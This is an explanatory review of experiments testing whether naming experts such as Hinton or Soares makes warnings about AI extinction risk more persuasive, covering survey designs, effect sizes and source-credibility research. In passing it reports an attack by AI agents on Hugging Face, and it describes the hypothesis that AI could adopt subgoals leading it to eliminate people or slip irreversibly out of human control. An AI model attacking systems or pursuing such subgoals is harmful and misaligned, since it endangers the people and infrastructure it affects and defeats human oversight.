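# Expert, scientist and industry-leader cues in experiments on AI risk attitudes

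## Expert cues and how experiments test them

An expert cue is information about who holds a view, offered as a reason to hold it. Such cues are common in public discussion of risk from artificial intelligence. Since 2023, several of the scientists behind the field's dominant methods and the heads of some of its largest companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Journalists and campaigners usually repeat these warnings with the speaker's name and title. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the name and title affect how worried people become, for example whether someone who learns that a Nobel laureate fears catastrophe becomes more worried than someone who reads the same warning with no source given.

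Opinion polls cannot establish whether expert warnings change attitudes to AI risk. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a September 2026 American poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The poll followed warnings from industry figures, which may have increased concern. But the public had other reasons to worry that summer, including an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the poll alone cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effects of these other events.

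### The warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped to develop neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. That May, he told a conference at MIT that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us", according to *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (the top prize in computer science) with Hinton, was "pretty much aligned" with him, though more optimistic. But Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, called the talk of extinction "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do, even though Hinton has invested in his company. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade there.

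On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It contains no argument or probability estimate. The organisers wanted, among other things, to make it widely known that a growing number of experts take the most severe risks seriously, so the list of signatories is arguably the larger part of the message.

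Three company heads signed the extinction statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did the Turing Award winners Hinton, Bengio and Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, along with several writers of standard AI textbooks and AI professors from Chinese universities. Specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed, as did a former president of Estonia. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders from Meta had not signed, and that the organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

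In October 2024, Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Press release*, 2024). The prize did not change Hinton's reasons for fearing AI, but he expected it to change how people received them: "It will make people take me more seriously" (University of Toronto, *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*, 2024). Experiments can test this prediction about the effect of an expert cue.

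A second statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, followed on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Hinton and Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, actors, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, but no head of a leading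 AI company. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the day of release and 134,015 in a later tally.

The 2025 signatories endorsed a specific policy, whereas someone can sign the extinction statement without favouring any particular law. A person can also sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, since a small chance of so large a loss may still deserve priority.

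Expert warnings about AI multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that humans would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon, and that leading AI pioneers backed the warning. Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators on 16 September. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. Many respondents have therefore probably seen such warnings before an experiment starts, in which case it can measure only the effect of one more exposure.

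### Cue and argument

Hinton has argued that AI could turn on people without any human villain, because a system may form subgoals of its own on the way to the goal it has. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports the argument. Here is a version with no attribution, the attribution being the part of a message that names its source:

> Even if nobody intends harm, an AI system may adopt subgoals that lead it to get rid of people.

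And here is the same sentence with one:

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, warns that an AI system may adopt subgoals that lead it to get rid of people, even if nobody intends harm.

Both versions contain the same argument, which a reader can judge, regardless of who wrote it, by asking why a system would adopt such subgoals. The second version adds a different kind of reason, that someone who ought to know believes the claim. This may persuade a reader who has not followed the reasoning about subgoals, and it is not obviously foolish to be persuaded this way. Most people cannot check claims about neural networks themselves, so for them the opinion of someone who can is evidence.

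In 2026, Hinton and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed about how much evidence an expert's estimate provides. When an interviewer asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, he challenged the cue directly: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) pairs this remark with Hinton's own admission, a month earlier, that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hinton's reply in October, in which he argued that people who heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it. The bus comparison works just as well without Hinton's name, but nearly all the force of the 10% figure comes from who chose it.

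### Four kinds of cue

The most familiar kind of cue is a named person. Respondents rely on what they already know about that person, which for Hinton may be a great deal or nothing, so experimenters usually add a description such as "Nobel laureate" or "former Google researcher". Mentioning the prize emphasizes Hinton's expertise, while mentioning Google may suggest to some respondents that he has inside knowledge and to others that he is compromised by his past work there.

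A message can also identify its source only by type, such as "an AI scientist" or "the head of an AI company". Respondents then don't need to recognise anyone, but the types overlap. In its list of signatories, the Center for AI Safety puts Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", though all three run AI companies. "Nobel laureate" is just as imprecise, since only Hinton, of the laureates whom Hardin names as signatories in 2025, won the prize for work on AI.

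When respondents are told that hundreds of scientists share a view, they may raise their estimate of the proportion of experts who hold it. Researchers call this estimate the perceived consensus. A long list of signatures can raise it even when most experts in the field did not sign.

The last kind of cue is a quoted number, such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. Reports differ on what this estimate refers to. Constantin gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity, while Scribner gives it as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. Seeing a number can also shift respondents' own estimates toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and this shift may have little to do with who gave the number.

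### From before-and-after to changing only the name

The easiest design to run is a before-and-after survey, in which researchers ask people a question, give them the warning, and ask the question again. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used this design at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the study and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at the talk that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the mean estimated chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

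Something in the evening probably changed their views, but it is hard to say what. The audience heard a speaker with a title, but they also heard his arguments for about 13 minutes, a conversation of about 35 minutes in which Greg Kestin, the other author, raised objections, and then questions from the floor. No comparison group answered the questions twice without attending. Kestin and Soares concede that people may have felt social pressure to give higher figures the second time. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to skip the second, the results from the 89 who answered both overstate the shift.

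Random assignment deals with most of this. The experimenter randomly chooses who reads the warning and who reads nothing or something irrelevant, so the two groups differ on average only in what they have read. The difference between them afterwards is the effect of the whole message. But an article or video combines source, argument, images and tone. This is a bundled treatment, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the other elements.

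To isolate the source, the experimenter has to keep the message the same word for word and change the attribution alone. One way is to show some people the message with a name and others the message without it. Another is to show everyone a name and vary which one. It may help to see the designs side by side, with invented figures for average worry on a ten-point scale:

| What the group reads | Average worry |
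|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 |
| The warning, no name | 5.6 |
| The warning, under Hinton's name | 5.8 |
| The warning, under a company head's name | 5.5 |

A researcher who ran only the first and third groups would find a rise of 0.8 and might attribute all of it to Hinton's name, which accounts for only 0.2. A researcher who ran only the last two would find a gap of 0.3 but could not tell that one name had raised worry and the other had lowered it. Testing whether a cue makes people more worried therefore requires comparing the named warning with the unnamed one, because comparing two names shows only which one leaves people more worried.

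When a message names no source, readers may supply one, perhaps the university running the survey or a newspaper they imagine published the text. The baseline then contains a cue that nobody chose. Comparing different named sources avoids this problem because every reader is given a source, which is a good reason to run both comparisons if the budget allows. Messages that quote a number need an extra step, because deleting the number changes what the message claims. Experimenters can vary the name and the number independently to separate the effect of the person's standing from the effect of the number.

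### What the experiments measure

After the message, researchers may ask respondents how credible the source seems, how worried they are, what probability they give to a catastrophe, or whether they support a policy such as regulation or a pause. These answers need not change together. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with the extinction statement and that the median adult put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 15%, but that 68% worried at most a little about AI in daily life.

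A cue can therefore change one outcome without changing another. Someone might rate Hinton as highly credible and raise their own estimate from 5% to 10%, yet feel no different. High credibility ratings alone are weak evidence of persuasion, since people can trust a source that tells them only what they already thought. Some outcomes also have little room to rise. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares also asked whether people agreed with the extinction statement, using its wording without naming its signatories. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed, so agreement could rise by at most seven percentage points, and it rose to 96%. The share who agreed strongly had more room to grow, and rose from 73% to 85%.

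### How small an effect a study can detect

A few words of attribution are unlikely to change anyone's mind very much, so the number of respondents matters a good deal. Take two groups of n people each, and measure the outcome in standard deviations, the usual gauge of how widely answers spread. Chance alone makes the gap between the two group averages vary, with a standard error of √(2/n). For an experiment to have an 80% chance of passing the conventional 5% significance test, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and 0.84 more so that four experiments in five get past it. This gives a rule of thumb:

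smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations

The smallest gap a study can reliably detect is 0.56 standard deviations with 50 people per group, 0.40 with 100, and 0.13 with 1,000. If answers on the ten-point worry scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, those gaps are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.3 points. Even the largest study would usually fail to detect the hypothetical Hinton effect of 0.2 points, which would take about 2,450 people per group to detect reliably.

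A small study that finds no significant effect has therefore not shown that the cue does nothing. Small studies can also exaggerate effects. With 50 people per group, an estimate must reach about 0.39 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant estimate of a smaller true effect overstates its size. Testing whether a cue works differently on, say, Democrats and Republicans is harder still. If the sample divides evenly between them, the smallest detectable difference between the two effects is twice the figure in the formula. Researchers can improve precision by asking the question before the message as well as after it, in both experimental groups. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, the smallest detectable difference falls by 40%, but people who have already given a number may stick to it.

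## Articles, videos and talks in which experts give the warning

Many tests of AI risk messages use published material, such as a CNN clip or a newspaper column. This makes them realistic, since people seldom encounter an expert's warning as a single sentence with a name attached. But these items combine the expert's warning with other content, so if they make people more worried, the expert is only one possible reason.

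### News items about Hawking, Musk and others

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, began running such tests in December 2022. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants from the online panel Prolific. Participants answered questions, read or watched one item, and then answered the same questions again. There was no control group.

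Four of the ten items had titles that mentioned someone giving a warning. A CNN video and a CNBC article named Stephen Hawking, another video named Elon Musk, and an article in the Dutch newspaper AD mentioned an unnamed former Google executive. The other six were a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, two articles in the Dutch daily Trouw, and one each in Salon, Vox and the Washington Post. Hawking was a physicist and Musk is a businessman, so no title named an AI scientist.

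The main measure was an open question that asked participants to list, in order of probability, three events they thought could cause human extinction within 100 years. The Existential Risk Observatory accepted "robots" or "computers" as a mention of AI, but not "technology". A participant counted as more aware if AI moved up the list after the item or appeared on it for the first time. Between 26% and 64% of participants met this standard, depending on the item, and the average was 40%. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, and the mean across all 500 rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

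On the percentage question, the Observatory also counted how many people gave a higher figure the second time, and treated a lower figure as "no effect". In a comment on Otto's summary, Vasco Grilo objected that this hides any negative effects and gives small and large rises equal weight. If an article had no effect, but slightly careless answers meant that 20 of the 50 readers went up and 20 went down, the count would still show that it had raised awareness in 40% of them. The rise in the mean avoids this problem because lower answers offset higher ones.

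The list question is mostly safe too, because only about 7% of participants listed AI beforehand and hardly anyone could move it down. But people who have just spent several minutes on AI and extinction will probably think of AI when they list causes of extinction, whether or not they now consider it more likely.

The CNN video did especially well, and readers of the summary disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested it was because Hawking had a reputation as a genius and was not a polarising figure like Musk. Jakub Kraus doubted this. The CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, and its effects were unremarkable. Most of the CNN video, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker and author whom Kraus thought an excellent speaker.

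Kraus's comparison is good, but it doesn't rule out that Hawking had an effect. One item was a video and the other an article, and across the ten surveys videos had larger effects than articles. Hawking's name may also make people listen more closely to whoever speaks next. To isolate his effect, the Observatory would have had to show some participants the same video with Hawking edited out.

A second round in April 2023 covered seven more items, with 50 Americans for each. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* added a question about concern, rated from 0 to 10. The changes in the mean estimate are approximate.

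| Item | Raised AI on their list | Change in mean estimate (points) | Change in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time (Barten and Yampolskiy) | between 30% and 48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggested that the CNBC, CNN and Time items may have done well because they featured well-known people or university professors. Its figures give this only mixed support. Time published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds no university post, and one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science. But Yudkowsky's essay raised the mean estimate by nearly three times as much. The texts also differed, and with 50 readers each, some of the gap may be chance.

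The Existential Risk Observatory put more weight on trust in the outlet. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, against 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. An outlet is also a source, so even an article that quotes nobody has an attribution. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the first round, warned that Prolific's users are quite liberal and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative sample might have trusted Fox more and ranked the outlets differently.

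### Headlines with a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) had a control group and far more participants. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

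Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read five headlines about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and some would pass a significance test by chance, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Both five-point results remained significant after the adjustment, but the ten-point result did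 not, with its p-value rising from 0.04 to 0.25.

These changes are small. 0.28 is 7% of the range of the five-point scale, and 0.31 is about 3% of the range of the ten-point scale. The capability question is also an imperfect measure of worry. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone may think AI capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

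The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, those who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference well within chance.

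The design does not show whether experts contributed to the rise. News headlines about AI catastrophe often begin by naming the person who gives the warning, as the CNBC article on Hawking did, and a rewritten headline may keep or drop the name. Hoes and Gilardi grouped their headlines by theme rather than by who gave the warning, and no group read the same headlines without the attributions.

The tone of a warning can also change along with the speaker. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports an experiment done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. It assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or, in the control group, none. All three articles warned that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, another focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

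The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which somewhat weakened its effect. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it the most, though not significantly more than the other two.

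There was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between them may have mattered, and Johanna concedes having tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about the news items. If people respond more to a frightened scientist than to a calm one, the fear may be causing the response. And if they also find the frightened scientist less believable, the scientist who raises worry more could get the lower credibility rating.

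### A talk at Harvard

The median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard book talk, but this overstates the change. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges of probability and coded each answer at the midpoint of its range, so the median could move only in jumps, in this case from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down, so the mean rose by only about six points. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised both sets of answers.

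The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 82% of the 89 respondents said they had already encountered the arguments at least a moderate amount. Even before the talk, the share who agreed with the extinction statement was far higher than among American voters in a 2023 poll (70%) or Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey (roughly 40%). It is unclear which way this biases the result, because people who attend such a talk may be unusually willing to believe the speaker, but many of them had already made up their minds.

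There was no control group, but 29 people moved one way and 6 the other, which suggests that the evening had an effect. If people had simply answered inconsistently, about as many would have moved down as up. Social pressure may still account for part of the shift.

People who knew less beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
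| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, whereas the others had already taken them into account. Another is that newcomers relied more on the speaker's standing because they were the least able to judge the arguments for themselves. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from it whether Soares or his arguments changed people's minds.

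An argument is harder to separate from its source in a talk than in an article, where an experimenter can remove the byline. The audience takes in Soares's manner and confidence along with his reasoning, and the Harvard Division of Science added to his credibility by co-hosting the event. The closest thing to a clean test would be for one person to give the same talk to several audiences with different introductions, though the audiences' questions would still differ.

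### AI researchers as the audience

None of the self-described experts at Harvard raised their estimate, but there were only ten of them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, most of them academic researchers, and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts, three of which were warnings. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued for worrying about AI that pursues the wrong goals. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, wrote mainly about the dangers of other technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a dramatic near future. The fourth text, used as the baseline, was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI.

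Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, among them "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Their answers moved slightly, but not significantly, towards concern, and the four texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews that a short reading does not change. That may be right, but the study was so small that it had little chance of showing otherwise. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a study with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 standard deviations or more, or roughly 0.5 if answers before and after correlate at 0.8, and few messages on any topic have effects that large.

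Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, and Field concludes that expert-backed views were generally better received than alarmist scenarios. But the texts differed in many ways besides their authors, so Russell may simply have written the better argument. Some of the written comments suggest this, because in them readers criticized reasoning rather than reputation. One reader complained of people who "extrapolate naively from a graph". AI researchers can check such claims themselves, so a famous name should matter less to them than to the general public.

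### Asking people to choose between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, October 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The study came from the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, and the campaign agency Blue State. Respondents saw four messages on each of 15 screens and picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times.

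Jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, which prevents them from rating everything highly. But it yields only relative scores, so a message's rank doesn't show whether it made people more worried or changed their minds. Participants didn't report how worried they were before and after the test, so the result can help campaigners choose between messages but doesn't show whether a warning works.

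Each theme's average is based on three messages, so it can also depend heavily on wording. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, written as a patient's story about an AI therapist. Without that message, the theme's average would have been around zero. Unlucky wording could similarly have lowered the average for existential risk.

The messages varied in tactic as well as theme. Trippenbach and colleagues report that for jobs and children, messages that described a tangible risk did better than those that used other tactics, including "appeals to consensus". These appeals are the closest the test comes to an expert cue, but the discussion does not specify whose consensus they cited. It could be that of scientists or of ordinary Americans, which would give people quite different reasons to agree. Either way, the messages being compared differ in more than their source.

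The paper also argues that warnings from authority figures since 2023 have failed to mobilise the public. Part of its evidence is that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. But nobody knows how many searches there would have been without the warnings, and people can become more worried without searching.

### If the expert were removed

Some of these results would probably look the same with no expert involved. Hoes and Gilardi's respondents rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones even in the control group, which had read no headlines, so scientists' names in the headlines can't explain that ranking. Existential risk might also have stayed last in the Seismic test whoever was speaking, if people care more about their jobs than about extinction, but this is a guess.

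The CNBC article seems to depend more on its expert, because its news was that Stephen Hawking had given a warning. Without him there would have been no story, but the same warning might have worried readers just as much. Removing Soares from the Harvard talk would have meant cancelling it or finding another speaker, with a different reputation and manner.

An expert's contribution can be larger than the effect of the whole item. If a trusted name adds 0.5 points of worry and an alarmist tone takes away 0.3, the item adds only 0.2. A strong argument can also offset the effect of a speaker whom people dislike.

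Headlines would be the easiest of these materials to test properly, since an experimenter can delete a name without changing anything else, but the test would need a large sample. Suppose a quarter of Hoes and Gilardi's 0.28-point effect came from names, and answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 4,600 people in each of two groups, while their largest experiment had 4,800 people in total.

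## What makes a source credible, and how AI scientists and companies are rated

A warning should gain more from a person's name when readers consider that person credible. Psychologists divide source credibility into expertise, which is how much the audience thinks the source knows the truth, and trustworthiness, which is how much it thinks the source will tell the truth. A source can seem to have one without the other. A reader may believe that the head of an AI company knows how dangerous the systems are but wouldn't admit it, or that an actor who signs an open letter is sincere but knows little about the subject.

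### Oppenheimer and Pravda

In a classic experiment, Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, kept the text of an article the same and changed the name at the end. Students in a Yale history course read four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. For each topic, Hovland and Weiss picked one source that students would trust and one they wouldn't. The article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine carried the name of either Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, or Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey beforehand, 94% of students called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% called Pravda trustworthy. Each article also came in two versions that drew opposite conclusions from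 much the same facts, and either source could appear under either version.

The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and gave them again straight after reading. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's conclusion and subtracted those in which one moved away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students scored about equally well on a quiz about the articles' facts whichever source was named, so they had learned what the distrusted sources wrote but were less willing to accept it. The effect varied by topic. For submarines the figures were 36% and zero, while for cinemas the distrusted source, a gossip columnist, had a slightly higher figure than Fortune magazine.

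Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. The net figure had fallen by 10.7 points for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points for distrusted ones, to about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that students remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source. More than half could still name the source when asked, but on their account it didn't come to mind when students gave their opinion on submarines. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and the significance test compared the fall with the rise, so the rise on its own may have been due to chance.

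An expert's name might therefore affect people's worry about AI for only a few weeks. But news about AI risk often mentions Hinton, and reminders seem to matter. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, a trusted source's advantage had almost vanished after three weeks, but it was as large as ever among people the experimenters reminded of the source. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) includes both results in its review of such studies.

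Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they acknowledged that they could not tell how much Oppenheimer had persuaded students and how much Pravda had put them off, though they suspected it was mostly the latter.

### When the source matters most

According to dual-process theories of persuasion, people can judge a message by thinking through its arguments or by going by something simpler, such as who is speaking. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, described the second as following rules of thumb, such as that what experts say is usually true. Following such a rule takes little effort but leads to more mistakes, so Chaiken expected people to weigh the arguments when they cared about getting the answer right.

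Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. The students heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some were told that the exam might start the next year, when they might have to sit it themselves, and others that it might start in ten years. The recording gave either strong or weak arguments. The experimenters said it was based on a report by either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school.

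When the exam was ten years off, students agreed more with the commission than with the school class. When it was a year off, the source made no significant difference, and argument quality mattered more than for the distant exam.

The students also rated how qualified the author was, from 1 to 11. The commission scored 6.8 and the high school class 5.7, a surprisingly small gap. Strong arguments made much more difference, raising the rating from 4.9 to 7.6. People evidently judge expertise by what someone says as well as by titles. If respondents rate Hinton as highly credible after reading his warning, this may be because they found the argument good, and they might have thought the same of it under another name.

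Chaiken's first experiment found a similar pattern when it varied the speaker's likeability rather than expertise. Students who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the speaker's likeability, while the others did the reverse. About ten days later, opinions based on the arguments had lasted better than those based on liking the speaker.

### Which way this points for AI catastrophe

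It is hard to say whether an AI catastrophe is more like the exam next year or the exam in ten years. It would affect everyone, but people who think it is decades away may not feel that it concerns them, and so may rely more on the source. Few people can judge whether an AI system would adopt dangerous subgoals, which should also make them rely on the source.

However, many people already have a view. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. To study such cases, Kumkale and colleagues combined 53 comparisons of a credible source with a less credible one, covering about 4,500 people. They separated topics on which people probably already had an attitude, such as gun control, from topics on which they could not have had one, such as a fictitious product.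 The figures below give the credible source's advantage in standard deviations.

| Audience | Straight after the message | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Knowledge made a significant difference only among people without a prior attitude. The third row seems closest to the case of AI, because most people have some attitude toward it but little technical knowledge. A credible source would then have an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation, less than half its advantage among people new to a topic.

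Even this estimate probably overstates the effect of Hinton's name. It compares a source people trust with one they don't, and the difference between a trusted name and no name is presumably smaller. Kumkale and colleagues also left out studies in which participants did not notice the intended difference in credibility. By the rule of thumb given earlier, an experiment needs about 145 people per group to detect an effect of 0.33 reliably, and about 575 per group if the real effect is half that.

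After more than three years of headlines about extinction, the third row still seems the better guess, though there is a case for a larger estimate. Someone can feel uneasy about AI without having considered whether it could kill everyone, and may be forming an opinion on that question for the first time. Kumkale and colleagues also suggest that people who doubt their own attitudes may give new information more weight.

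### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared how Americans see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed adults from a randomly recruited national panel, with 1,538 to 1,716 people in each survey. Respondents rated climate scientists in November 2023 and the other two groups in February 2024 and February 2025.

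The ratings cover five factors: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether their field corrects its own mistakes, and whether it brings benefits. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. A higher score is always more favourable, even where the statement describes a fault. These are eight of the 13:

| Subject of the statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
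|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit to the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Americans doubt the trustworthiness of AI scientists more than their competence. AI scientists score 2.97 on trustworthiness, 0.59 points below scientists in general, but trail them by only 0.26 on competence. The trustworthiness scores in 2024 were almost the same, at 2.99 for AI scientists and 3.60 for scientists in general. Still, 2.97 is close to the middle of the scale, so the average respondent has no firm view of AI scientists' honesty.

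Walter and colleagues trace the poor overall rating mainly to prudence, and within prudence to the statement about unintended consequences, on which AI scientists got their lowest score. They did nearly as well as scientists in general on the other two prudence statements, which concern cutting corners and feeling superior to others. In the version for science in general, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation (FASS) survey questions*, respondents judge whether science "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Someone can believe this of AI, as Hinton presumably does, without thinking badly of the people who work on it. Part of the low rating may therefore reflect the same worry that expert warnings are supposed to cause.

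Political ideology had little to do with how people rated AI scientists. In 2025, liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, averaged over all the statements. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists, 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists.

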